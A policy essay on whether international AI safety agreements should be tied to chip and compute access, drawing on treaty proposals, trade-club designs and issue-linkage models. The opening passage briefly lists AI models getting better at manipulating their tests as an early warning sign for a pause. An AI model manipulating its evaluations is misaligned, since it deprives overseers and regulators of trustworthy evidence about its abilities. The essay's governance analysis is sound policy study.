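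*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) calls for a pact that limits AI developers. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Her pact would list early warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of chips. If the signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause certain steps that the governments had agreed on in advance.

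Each government slows down in exchange for confidence that the other is slowing down too. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and harmful enough to the cheater, that complying is the better choice. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes one way to detect cheating, in which inspectors work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and check the hardware by hand.

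The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is the most detailed of these plans. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed it in 2025 in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. National AI safety institutes would set a limit on training compute. They or other public bodies would test each model above that limit during development, with access to its inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make sure development paused. Other auditors would check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute they used. Scholefield and her co-authors think the treaty would be ineffective without both the United States and China.

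The treaty covers only safety, and none of its provisions offers a state chips, models or money. But Scholefield and her co-authors write in their conclusion that putting an agreement into effect may also require incentives, and that benefit sharing and trade are the most promising ones.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* follows a similar pattern. It starts with a small set of safety measures, including a model register and tripwires, and a body to make sure that states adopt them. Later, states that fell short of global standards could lose access to markets. This trade penalty is much like the one Trager and colleagues proposed, and it would be added after states had joined the safety agreement.

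### What outsiders could do

A safety-only agreement between a few states leaves others free to become the compute havens that Belfield fears. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would probably catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. These are guesses about how far behind the followers are, and the researchers add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

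Supporters of a narrow deal can reply that two years would be well worth having, and that members could use them to bring in others. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance as fields where states began with practical steps to reduce risk and built larger systems on them. The essay suggests a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting AI incidents as one such step.

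The case for negotiating safety on its own is strongest for modest commitments between the United States and China, and weakest for the worldwide halt that some of the people most worried about AI want. If Indonesia stays out of an agreement on reporting accidents, the United States and China still learn about each other's accidents. But a developer who moved to Indonesia with enough chips could undo a halt. To prevent that, the members would have to keep chips out of Indonesia or give its government a reason to cooperate, and either approach would tie safety to access. MIRI's researchers expect the United States and China to be able to attract nearly every other state, but their plan still includes both inducements and sanctions.

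### Access without safety conditions

Development-first critics argue from the needs of poorer countries. Clinics and schools there could use AI now, and their governments may see little reason to wait while the United States and China argue about superintelligence.

Some of these critics also dispute that access is a gift. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object that talk of "benefits" seems to deny "the extractive roots of these profits". If AI companies' profits depend partly on what they have taken from poorer countries, then providing access is closer to repaying a debt. Wiaterek and Snoeij are also distrustful because countries that supply genetic resources for medical research usually don't get the resulting benefits, such as products for use in pandemics, despite several international agreements. A government that remembers this will want access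 before it makes any commitments.

Safety conditions would also give the states that can supply chips a large say in whether, for example, Kenya's safety law is good enough for Kenya to keep its chips. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect the rivalry between the United States and China to make this worse, because poorer countries already have to choose between the two as allies and suppliers. They warn that the US government could use benefit sharing to reinforce its dominance.

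China, a developer state, has made the plainest official complaint of this kind. Thorbecke reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping said the world must keep AI under human control, but opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". Xi was defending China's interests, and his government is promoting its own AI cooperation organisation. His words may appeal to adopter governments that have lost access to American chips, but they don't show what those governments would accept in a negotiation.

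Conditional access has to be easy to withdraw, which makes it risky to rely on. Wiaterek and Snoeij say that this kind of sharing "may mirror dependency". For example, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone. A ministry in another country that had moved its services to Fable 5 in those three days would have lost them through no fault of its own. By mid-July, MacCarthy and Schonander report, the government had lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States.

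But no safety agreement was in force in June, or in November, when companies in Singapore lost their licence-free access to chips. With safety kept out of the bargain, the US government still controlled access and could restrict it on whatever grounds it liked. A treaty that listed the grounds for cutting off a country, and let that country appeal, would restrain the supplier as well as the recipient. Adopter states might reasonably prefer such a treaty to the current arrangement, provided they helped to write the list.

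Middle powers and poorer states may have some bargaining power. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could demand better terms because it is the largest open market for big technology companies and the second-largest market for OpenAI. Eileen Donahoe argued at a panel that middle powers and poorer states could influence AI safety by pooling their resources and using their markets as leverage, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. A small country with few customers would have to rely on others to bargain for it.

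The most serious objection to unconditional access is that it could spread dangerous abilities. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help a hospital fix its systems or help a criminal break into them. Once people have downloaded an open model, they can remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. Wiaterek and Snoeij list the tension between benefit sharing and AI risks as a question for further research, and Wiaterek's later framework excludes unsafe access.

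Much of the disagreement is therefore about where to attach the conditions. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that block sensitive questions about biology and cybersecurity. A hospital in Kenya can use such a model online without the Kenyan government making any promises about its laws. Chips have no comparable filter today, so whoever runs a large data centre can train a model there without safeguards unless someone checks. A supplier that wants to prevent this needs the cooperation of the host government or the company that runs the site.

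## The case for agreements among willing states with optional parts

A government can report AI accidents whether or not anyone offers it chips, but a country that exports chips has good reason to ask how the buyer will guard them. Some proposals therefore have a small group of states agree on safety first and offer access in separate agreements that other states can join or ignore. A dispute about chips or money then need not delay the safety rules.

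### A convention with separate protocols

One legal form for such an agreement is the framework convention. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe it as a treaty in which states first accept broad obligations and later fill in the details through further agreements called protocols. For example, the United Nations climate convention of 1992 set a general aim, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added emissions targets for richer countries.

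The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published a plan of this kind for AI, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024). States would first agree on shared aims and principles and set up a regular conference, then negotiate and sign protocols one at a time. Cass-Beggs and colleagues sketch nine protocols, including one on catastrophic risks, one on access to safe AI tools and one on sharing the economic gains.

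Supporters of this approach would start early on the safety protocol because the harm could be enormous and come within a few years. They also think states may find it easier to agree on avoiding a catastrophe than on the other subjects. A core group could adopt this protocol first while talks on access and money continued.

The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by risk. The lowest tier would need no international rules, and developers in the second would need a licence based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build and run systems in the third tier, and nobody could build those in the fourth until better safeguards existed. Developer states would have to give up a lot, since an American company whose next model fell into the third tier would have to leave the work to a laboratory that the United States might share with China. Cass-Beggs and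 colleagues admit that it is still unclear how to get states to join bodies that limit their own AI investment. Separate protocols don't solve this, because a state can sign the convention and skip the protocol that would restrict it most.

Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a broad convention that also contains specific duties from the start, on subjects where states already agree. The Council of Europe's AI convention shows why specific duties matter. Negotiators spent about two years on it before it opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join, according to GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026). But each country can decide how the convention applies to private companies, which train most frontier models.

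Other plans treat safety and access separately. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed one organisation to set safety standards and another to spread access to advanced AI. They suggested, more speculatively, that access could give states a reason to join a safety regime. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) likewise lists a framework for evaluating frontier AI and a framework for access as separate goals for a United Nations forum.

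### Clubs within the trade system

Trade economists have thought longer about how optional agreements should treat outsiders. In 2006 the economist Robert Lawrence proposed turning the WTO into a "club of clubs". Under his rules, as described in *Alternatives to consensus at the WTO* (Levy, 2010), every WTO member could attend the talks on a new agreement, but none would have to join. Members could not later impose the agreement on everyone, as they had done in the Uruguay Round with agreements from the 1970s that many countries had no part in writing. Governments also could not trade concessions between clubs, or punish a breach in one club by withdrawing benefits in another.

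Levy sees a drawback in each of the first two rules. Governments that don't intend to join could use their seats to stall the talks or weaken the result, and a promise never to extend an agreement to everyone gives up the chance of a global rule. Lawrence kept the basic idea in a later paper, *How to Save the WTO with More Flexible Trading Rules* (2022), which proposes that all members follow a limited set of common rules while willing groups go further on particular subjects.

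In *Open Plurilateral Agreements, Global Spillovers and the Multilateral Trading System*, Hoekman and Sabel (2020) go further and argue that small agreements can be better than a package, even when a package is possible. An open plurilateral agreement covers one subject, any WTO member can join it later, and members don't discriminate against countries that stay out. Its main use is to help regulators learn from each other. Because the agreement covers only one subject, a government can't accept a weaker product standard in return for lower tariffs, as it might in a broader trade deal.

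Hoekman and Sabel also think threats are of little use in such agreements, because good regulation benefits the country that adopts it. The argument applies to testing AI models but not to a halt on training dangerous ones. If Norway stopped its tests, France would gain nothing by stopping its own. But if China resumed training, the United States would have a strong reason to resume as well.

Hoekman and Sabel (2025), in *Managing the Trade-Climate Policy Interface Through Open Plurilateral Agreements*, propose a code of eight rules, several of which protect latecomers. A country that joined later would face no stricter terms than the founders did, and could meet them in stages if it needed time to build up its regulators. Members would have a binding duty to help countries that wanted to join but couldn't yet meet the standards. Outsiders could bring a formal complaint if members broke either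 promise. Hoekman and Sabel prefer separate agreements of this kind to using trade deals for environmental rules.

Although Hoekman and Sabel favor separation, they accept that governments need to link two policies when cooperation on one changes what governments gain from cooperation on the other. By this test, most development money can stay separate from security rules. Paying for AI in clinics, for example, has little effect on the value of reporting accidents. Chip exports belong with security rules because every large shipment changes what the buyer could train.

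Before the February 2026 summit in India, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed that adopter states form coalitions based on shared needs, whatever bloc they belong to. One coalition could arrange cloud and compute access, another could train and certify workers, and a third could work on supply chains. Their meetings could later host joint pilot projects on AI safety. States would work together first on something they want and then on safety, which reverses the order in the Canadian plan.

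### Three agreements for AI

Governments could use these ideas to write three agreements: a core agreement on safety for states that develop AI or make chips, an access protocol for states with matching security rules, and a development fund open to every country.

The safety core would need the United States, China and the main chip-making countries, such as South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Members would test frontier models, protect model weights, report serious accidents and agree on when a developer must pause. Either the United States or China could block the core by staying out, because the other would be unlikely to pause alone. The two could still sign without the Netherlands, but any control on chips would be weaker, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the best AI chips, would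 be harder to include because China would refuse to sign alongside it as a state. The safety core could copy the WTO, which avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a customs territory.

A state that develops AI would lose the benefit of its rivals' restraint if it stayed out of the agreement. Singapore would lose much less by staying out, namely a say in the tests and perhaps access to the accident reports.

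The access protocol would give Singapore a reason to join. Supplier states would export chips without individual licences to any country that matched the core's security rules. Singapore would have to keep a register of its chips, make data centres check their customers, and protect any model weights stored there. Under Hoekman and Sabel's approach, it would need to achieve the same results as the United States but could use its own procedures and qualify in stages, perhaps beginning with one data centre. Unlike most benefits of an open plurilateral agreement, the chips would go only to countries that met the standard, a restriction Hoekman and Sabel allow in agreements where regulators recognise each other's work.

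Suppliers could block the access protocol. The US government could refuse to sign it, or Congress could forbid the exports, and adopter states could not overrule either decision by voting. China could not veto an American offer, but it could make a competing one. A country outside the protocol would have to apply for licences case by case, as buyers in Singapore do now. This would hurt Singapore badly but barely affect a country without large data centres. If Singapore joined and then broke the security rules, it would lose its chips, but the safety core would stay in force.

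The fund could pay for internet connections, staff training, or the use of models in clinics. Any country could apply, including one that had joined neither of the other agreements. Donors could block the fund by not paying into it. A country that ignored the fund would lose only the grants, so the fund would give no government a reason to adopt safety rules.

Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, took first steps towards two of these agreements on 9 November 2026, when they signed a declaration in Paris. They promised common methods for testing frontier models and faster reporting of serious incidents. The developers also promised to build in ways to shut models down, even during training. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists neither the United States nor China as a signatory.

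The United States did sign the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. Nine other governments joined it, including Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Only Japan and the United Kingdom signed both declarations. Although Singapore signed, the American licence requirement for chips took effect there within days. An access protocol would have to promise more than this declaration did to be worth joining.

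### Safety without joining

Free-riding by outsiders, which critics raise as an objection to optional agreements, matters less when a few states cause most of the problem. Hoekman and Sabel make this point about industrial subsidies. They think an agreement among China, the European Union, Britain, Japan and the United States would capture most of the gains, so those five could tolerate free-riding by others. Even fewer states would need to agree on frontier AI, but it would do more damage if one of them refused.

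However, a compute haven would do more harm than a free-rider. Cass-Beggs and colleagues consider a future in which AI advances quickly and nobody has found a reliable way to control it. Members would then have to keep anyone outside the system from getting the computing power to build dangerous models. The access protocol would be optional only in name, because Singapore could decline to join but would then get no advanced chips from members. As the technology becomes more dangerous, this design becomes more like the chip-based schemes of Belfield and MIRI.

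### Rules written by a few

Excluded states may also doubt that a small club has the right to make rules that affect them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues similarly object that a few unrepresentative people in rich countries now make the main decisions about AI, and they want a globally representative process to decide on risks that everyone bears. But they would let a core group adopt the safety protocol first, though they want it to apply to every country eventually.

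That last aim conflicts with Lawrence's promise that nobody will force outsiders to join later. Kenya might skip the first talks because membership is voluntary, then find members enforcing the rules on it anyway a few years afterwards. Governments that expect the rules to become universal should therefore give Kenya a real part in writing them. Levy's warning about delay would then apply, but they could limit the delay by letting outsiders propose changes without giving them a veto.

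Defenders of agreements among willing states reply that the realistic alternatives are worse. *Delivering Plurilateral Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization*, a report published by the British government, lists these alternatives as closed and discriminatory clubs, no progress at all, or even the end of multilateral cooperation. Lawrence adds that when some countries kept new subjects out of the Doha talks, willing governments made rules on them outside the WTO. Similarly, a veto at the United Nations might only move AI safety talks to Washington and Beijing.

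This is a good argument for keeping a club open, but it does not show that outsiders have consented to its rules. Many separate clubs can also fragment a system. Basedow (2018), in *The WTO and the rise of plurilateralism*, sees this risk in trade, but also a chance to modernise the rules through clubs. Hoekman and Sabel's code would help with both problems, since members would have to publish what they do and report each year to the WTO's General Council, where outsiders also sit. A safety core could report to the United Nations in the same way, leaving out details that would help someone build a weapon.

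### Access promised for later

If governments settle safety first, developer states may get what they wanted and lose interest in providing access to compute. Cass-Beggs and colleagues offer a partial answer. They think governments are more likely to accept and honour promises to share AI's gains if they make those promises before the gains arrive. Their example is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away profits above some very high level, such as one percent of world output. A company can make this promise cheaply today because it will probably never earn that much. If it does, keeping the promise will be expensive, and its shareholders will have a strong reason to try to get out of it.

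The three-agreement design would protect Singapore fairly well. Singapore would tighten its rules when it joined the access protocol and the chips became available, so it would not make concessions in advance. The core members would also still have a reason to offer the chips, because they would want data centres in Singapore guarded for as long as the danger lasted.

Sierra Leone has less protection. It signed the Paris Declaration, whose signatories say they want AI to be "widely available to all" but promise no computing power or money. Developer states have little to fear from data centres in Sierra Leone, so they have little reason of their own to keep paying into the fund. They would let it lapse more easily than either of the other two agreements.

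Negotiators could prevent this by delaying the safety core until donors had paid into the fund. But that would tie the optional parts to the core again, and Congress could delay the safety rules by refusing to approve the money. It would be safer for donors to make a first payment when they sign the core, without making its rules depend on later payments. Poorer states could also insist on the binding duty to assist that Hoekman and Sabel propose. That duty would cover only help with meeting the rules, such as training inspectors, so Sierra Leone would still have to bargain separately for computing power.

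## When linking two issues helps agreement and when it blocks it

Poorer states that refused to sign until donors paid would risk the donors abandoning the deal. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of risk since the 1970s, mostly in trade and pollution. They have modeled which gains and losses make linkage worthwhile, and much of their reasoning also applies to chips and safety rules.

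### Two states

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most well-known attempts at linkage, a government with a stronger position or a veto on one issue seemed to be using it to get its way on others. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they added that linkage can also benefit both governments if each gives way on the issue it cares about less.

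Suppose a developer state and an adopter state are discussing safety rules and access to chips. The scores below are invented and show how much better or worse off each state would be than with no agreement. Safety rules alone are worth +6 to the developer state, because they would stop anyone from using the adopter state's data centres to train dangerous models. They are worth −2 to the adopter state, which would have to pay inspectors and turn away some customers. Access alone is worth −3 to the developer state, which would give up part of its lead, and +5 to the adopter state.

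Each agreement fails on its own because one of the two states would lose from it. Together, the agreements are worth 6 − 3 = +3 to the developer state and −2 + 5 = +3 to the adopter state, so both states sign.

The developer state could have offered money instead. If it paid 3 for the adopter state's signature on the safety rules, it would end up with the same +3, but the adopter state would have only +1. Access is the better offer because the developer state loses 3 by giving it and the adopter state gains 5. Governments also rarely pay each other cash for concessions, as Conconi (2018) notes in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, a survey of the economic literature.

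The trade works only if both totals are positive. A developer state that expected its chips to end up with a rival might score access at −7 instead of −3. Its total would be −1, so it would refuse the package however much the adopter state wanted it. The scores also treat each state as a single decision-maker, so they leave out the effect on domestic lobbies that Davis measured in farm talks.

### A third state

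Now suppose that the safety rules are mild, such as a duty to report accidents, and that three states are negotiating.

| | Developer state | Adopter state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | +6 | +1 | +1 |
| Access alone | −3 | +5 | −2 |
| Both together | +3 | +6 | −1 |

A safety agreement alone would pass, since every state gains from it. Adding compute access makes the third state lose 2, perhaps because it already rents out data centres and expects to lose customers to the adopter state. The package leaves the third state worse off than no agreement, so it blocks the package.

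Dropping access again may not rescue the safety agreement, because the adopter state now knows that it could have had +6 instead of +1. If refusing to sign safety alone leads either to the whole package or to nothing, the state risks losing 1 for a chance of gaining 5 more. That gamble is worth taking if it thinks the package has more than a one in six chance. This is the power play that Tollison and Willett described, with the state withholding its agreement on safety to get access.

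The adopter state could give up 2 of its 6 to compensate the third state. The totals would then be +3, +4 and +1, and no state would have a reason to block the package. But the developer state would still get 3 instead of the 6 it could have had. Access adds nothing overall in this example, since −3 + 5 − 2 = 0. It only moves gains from the other two states to the adopter, whereas in the two-state example it added 2.

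Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, analyses both situations using the zone of possible agreement, which is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Adding an issue can create or widen this zone, as it did for two states, or shrink or destroy it, as it did for three. Sometimes the added issue mainly lets the stronger side take more.

Adding or removing parties can have the same effects. One of Sebenius's examples is the sale of a business with uncertain profits. A buyer who fears risk more than the owner does will offer less than the owner wants. If the buyer brings in enough partners to split the risk, their combined offer can exceed the owner's price. In the three-state example, removing one state helps because the package benefits the other two. This solves the problem only if the safety rules still work without the third state.

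The order of the talks also matters. Conconi describes a model by Copeland (2000) in which countries that export polluting goods want to settle free trade before they discuss pollution. Free trade commits them to pollute more, which gives them a stronger position in the later talks. Countries that import those goods want to negotiate both at once. Similarly, an adopter state might want its chips first, because it could then demand more in return for limiting how it uses them.

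Linkage can also hurt states outside the deal. In a model by Limão (2007), which Conconi also reviews, a large country offers a small one lower tariffs in return for better labour or environmental standards. The large country may raise its tariffs on everyone else, because this makes the discount more valuable and lets it obtain larger concessions. A US government that exchanged chip access for safety commitments would have a similar reason to keep licences hard to get for countries that had not signed.

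### Whether states would vote to link

In these examples a state had to sign in order to gain. But a lower risk of catastrophe is a public good, so states that don't sign benefit too. Earlier economists had shown that tying such a good to a benefit that can be withheld from non-members can attract more members. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, asked whether states would agree to link the two, since no higher authority can make them. Their main example links pollution cuts to shared research. The discussion below substitutes safety for the pollution cuts and access for the research.

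The game has n identical states and three stages. In the first, the states vote on whether to link the two issues, and a single objection keeps them separate. In the second, each state decides what to sign. If the issues are linked, a state can only sign the joint agreement or stay out. If they are separate, it can sign the safety agreement, the access agreement, both or neither. In the third stage, the members of an agreement choose their policies together, as if they were one state, while each outsider chooses for itself.

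Before they vote, the states work out how many of them would sign in each case. Membership settles at a number where no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Call this number cₐ∗ for safety alone, cₜ∗ for access alone and cᵤ∗ for the linked agreement. The three numbers come in this order:

cₐ∗ < cᵤ∗ ≤ cₜ∗

Carraro and Marchiori assume that linkage brings more states into the safety agreement, because otherwise there would be little point in linking. Linkage can do this because a state that leaves the linked agreement loses its chips, which it would keep if it left a separate safety agreement.

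They prove the second part as follows. Suppose the linked agreement has seven members, more than a safety agreement could keep by itself. Each member would then do better on safety by leaving and free-riding, so it must be staying for access. A state that accepts safety rules to get access would prefer access without them, so a separate access agreement would also have at least seven members.

Linking a safety agreement to compute access brings more states into it, but some states that would have joined an agreement on access alone will stay out of the joint deal.

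Each state compares the two effects when it votes, and Carraro and Marchiori assume that it votes very cautiously. It supports linkage only if its worst outcome with linkage beats its best outcome without. Outsiders usually do better than members, so the worst outcome with linkage is to be a member. The best outcome without linkage is to sign the access agreement and free-ride on safety. If access is perfectly excludable, all n states would sign a separate access agreement, and they all vote to link when

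Pₐ(cᵤ∗) − Qₐ(cₐ∗) > Pₜ(n) − Pₜ(cᵤ∗)

P is an agreement's value to a member, and Q is its value to an outsider. The small letter shows whether the benefit comes from safety (a) or access (t), and the brackets contain the number of members. The table gives invented values for ten states.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| n | All the states, which would all sign a separate access agreement | 10 |
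| cₐ∗ | Members of a separate safety agreement | 3 |
| cᵤ∗ | Members of the linked agreement | 7 |
| Pₐ(cᵤ∗) | Worth of safety to a member when seven states take part | 8 or 5.5 |
| Qₐ(cₐ∗) | Worth of safety to an outsider when three states take part | 5 |
| Pₜ(n) | Worth of access to a member when all ten states take part | 6 |
| Pₜ(cᵤ∗) | Worth of access to a member when seven states take part | 5 |

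The left side of the condition is what a free-rider gains by joining the safety agreement as it grows from three members to seven. The right side is what a state loses when the group sharing access shrinks from ten to seven. If safety with seven members is worth 8, the gain is 8 − 5 = 3 and the loss is 6 − 5 = 1, so the states link the issues. If it is worth 5.5, the gain is only 0.5, which is less than the loss of 1, so the states keep the issues separate.

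Much of the disagreement over bundling AI safety with access is about whether the right number is closer to 8 or to 5.5. Suppose the first three members are the United States, China and the main chip exporter. If the other four would otherwise become compute havens, their membership adds a lot of safety. If they have few chips and no frontier developers, their membership adds very little safety, and the voters would be giving up some access to get it.

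The cautious voting rule can also block a link that some states would welcome. Suppose safety is worth 4 to each member of the three-state agreement. Each member then gets 4 + 6 = 10 without linkage and, in the less favourable version of the example, 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 with it. But the states vote before anyone knows which three will join the agreement. Every state compares 10.5 with the 11 it would get as a free-rider, and votes no. Carraro and Marchiori add that a majority vote would make linkage easier to adopt.

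### Leaks, and the fear of being left out

The condition changes if some of the benefit leaks to outsiders, as it might through smuggled chips or downloaded models. With enough leakage, some states would not sign even a separate access agreement. Without linkage, such a state then does best by free-riding on both agreements, and the right side of the condition becomes Qₜ(cₜ∗) − Pₜ(cᵤ∗). If an outsider could get access worth 6.5 without signing anything, the loss from linking would be 6.5 − 5 = 1.5 instead of 1, and the safety gain would have to be 0.5 larger to offset it.

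Outsiders sometimes do worse than members and still don't join, because one more member would make the agreement worth less to everyone in it. Being outside is then the worst outcome under linkage. With perfect exclusion, outsiders get no access, so a state that votes to link risks losing the 6 it would have had from a separate access agreement. It votes yes only if, as an outsider, it would gain more than 6 from the larger safety agreement. Carraro and Marchiori conclude that strict exclusion generally favours linkage because states gain less from free-riding on access, but in this case it also leaves outsiders worse off.

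Access can be worth more to each member when fewer countries share it. Carraro and Marchiori point out that firms in countries that share research gain partly by taking customers from firms elsewhere, an advantage that disappears once every country has joined. Something similar could happen with chips, because a country that rents out AI data centres earns more if its neighbours have none. If access were worth 7 to each member of a group of seven but only 6 to each member of a group of ten, the effect on access would favour linkage. The seven would then be gaining because the other three were left out, which is what development-first critics suspect.

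### More subjects, fewer members

Carraro and Marchiori consider only two issues. In *International Unions*, Alesina, Angeloni and Etro (2005), with the European Union in mind, ask how many subjects a group of countries should handle together. In their model, countries want different amounts of public spending, and all members must follow the policy that the country in the middle prefers. Members benefit from one another's spending, but a country with unusual preferences loses something from each shared policy that doesn't suit it. A union that covers more subjects therefore attracts fewer members.

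Alesina and colleagues compare two ways to decide which policies an international union controls. Under the first, members set no limits in advance and vote on every policy once the union exists. Under the second, they first vote on a list of shared policies and commit to leave everything else to national governments. The second method never produces a smaller union or a longer list of shared policies, and at least a majority of the union's members prefer the result. Without the commitment, the country with the median preferences would keep extending the union's powers, and countries that expected this would not join. The 2001 version, *The Political Economy of International Unions*, concludes that many countries will favour a union that concentrates on core activities.

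Kenya, for example, might accept a duty to report AI accidents but stay out if members could later vote to add rules on open models. Limiting the agreement to a fixed list of subjects would reassure it. The model fits compute access better than safety, though, because it assumes that only members benefit, so nobody can free-ride.

A package deal is stricter than a long list of issues because countries must accept all of it or none. Conconi and Perroni (2002) modelled this rule for trade and the environment, and Conconi's survey summarises the results. The rule can help countries reach a worldwide agreement on both subjects by stopping a group from agreeing only to the part it likes. This is more likely when the environmental stakes are small compared with trade and outsiders can easily free-ride on a partial environmental deal. The rule can do harm when environmental compliance is expensive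 and free-riding is difficult, because a single country may then find it attractive and feasible to stay out of everything.

Incident reporting looks like the first case for an adopter state that wants chips, because the rules impose little burden and the chips are worth a lot. A halt looks more like the second case for a developer state. Complying would be a heavy burden, and the state could not expect to free-ride, because its rivals would probably not stop training if it carried on. An all-or-nothing package might lose that state, even though it would have signed a smaller safety agreement.

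### Climate clubs

Most of the deals above offer states something new for joining, whereas *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposes penalising states that stay out. Nordhaus starts from what he calls the small coalition paradox. If ten equally large countries each set a carbon price without cooperating, each considers only its own tenth of the damage, so the price is a tenth of what would be best for the world. If two of them cooperate, each doubles its price. But as more countries join, the agreed price rises further above what each would choose alone, and a country saves more by leaving while the others keep cutting emissions. In Nordhaus's simple model, only groups of two or three countries are stable.

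Members of his club would agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and put the same small tariff on all imports from non-members. He calculates that if the United States stayed out, its extra emissions would do about $16 billion of damage a year to other countries. A 2 percent tariff would cost the United States about $10 billion a year, which is less than the damage but of the same order of magnitude.

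Within limits, a country gains from putting a tariff on imports, so club members would want to impose the penalty. Most sanctions lack this advantage. Blocking chip exports costs a country's own companies sales, and a ban on imports of AI services, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would hurt members that relied on those services.

Nordhaus is wary of rewards that members can divide up. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally and decisions need a majority. Two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining can continue without end. A development fund or a pool of chips could cause the same kind of dispute. A carbon price avoids it because countries negotiate only one number.

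Other work on climate clubs treats sharing as necessary. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments* calls redistribution "the price of sustaining participation" from countries that would otherwise lose their gains from trade. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rise. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) would give developing countries with low emissions until 2055 to reach net zero and would allow lower tariffs on those that stayed out of the club. The largest emitters would get neither concession.

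Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, tested the idea with a model of world trade that covers 18 industries. Ordinary carbon taxes at the border achieved only 3.4 percent of what the best worldwide carbon price could add to national policies. A climate club achieved 33 percent of the best possible cut in emissions with the European Union as its only founder, and 68 percent when the United States and China were founders too. In both cases every country joined, so members never had to use the club's tariffs.

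Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also found a limit to the carbon price a club can require. A higher price cuts each member's emissions further, but above some level countries prefer the penalty to joining. If the European Union and the United States founded the club, every country would join at prices up to $53 a ton. With China as a third founder, the limit would rise to $89. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face a similar choice between strict rules and wide membership, and they could set stricter rules if the United States and China both backed it. The dollar figures don't apply to AI, since nearly every country trades with the founders but only some want advanced chips.

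### Cheating after signing

Linkage can also make states more likely to keep their promises, but it changes nothing when cheating brings the same gain and loss on both issues. Suppose a state would gain 4 by neglecting its safety rules and later lose 3 when the others responded in kind, so it cheats. If the same numbers apply to compute access, a state that cheats on both gains 8 and loses 6, so it still cheats. Conconi credits this result to Bernheim and Whinston (1990), who were studying firms that fix prices in several markets.

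Linking the two agreements helps when one has a larger penalty than it needs and the other has too small a penalty. Suppose a state would gain 4 and lose 3 by breaching the safety agreement, so it would cheat. It would gain only 1 by secretly reselling its chips and would lose 5 if suppliers then cut it off, so it would keep the access agreement. If suppliers cut off chips for a breach of either agreement, a state that cheats on both gains 5 and loses 8, so it complies with both. Conditional access is designed to use the access agreement's spare penalty in this way.

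The penalties that enforce one agreement may not be strong enough to enforce a second as well. In a model by Limão (2005), linking two independent policies strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other. If safety commitments were added to a compute deal, chip suppliers might have to relax the conditions on chip use to keep states from breaking the whole deal.

*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* adds that the effect of linkage depends on whether the issues are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, success on one makes the other matter less, and a state that loses both suffers more than the two separate losses combined, so linkage strengthens enforcement. If they are complements, success on one makes the other matter more. Linkage then weakens enforcement, and governments may do better to give each issue to an independent national agency.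 Chips and safety could be complements, because a country that runs its hospitals on AI has more reason to care whether AI is safe.

### Where the models simplify

Carraro and Marchiori leave out the burden of negotiating, but they explain that any extra burden from linked talks can be added to the right side of their condition. In the favourable version of the ten-state example, the safety gain was 3 and the access loss was 1, so linkage fails if the extra delay and diplomatic effort reduce each state's gain by more than 2. This burden grows with the number of issues and countries. Conconi thinks this may explain why governments link issues more often in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones.

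The assumption that all states are identical is harder to fix. In the model, any seven of the ten states provide the same amount of safety, but seven members that included the United States and China would provide far more than seven adopter states. Differences between countries can also make cooperation harder. Bourany (2024) points out that a carbon tax changes the incomes of countries that buy or sell fossil fuels, and argues that such effects make countries even less willing to act.

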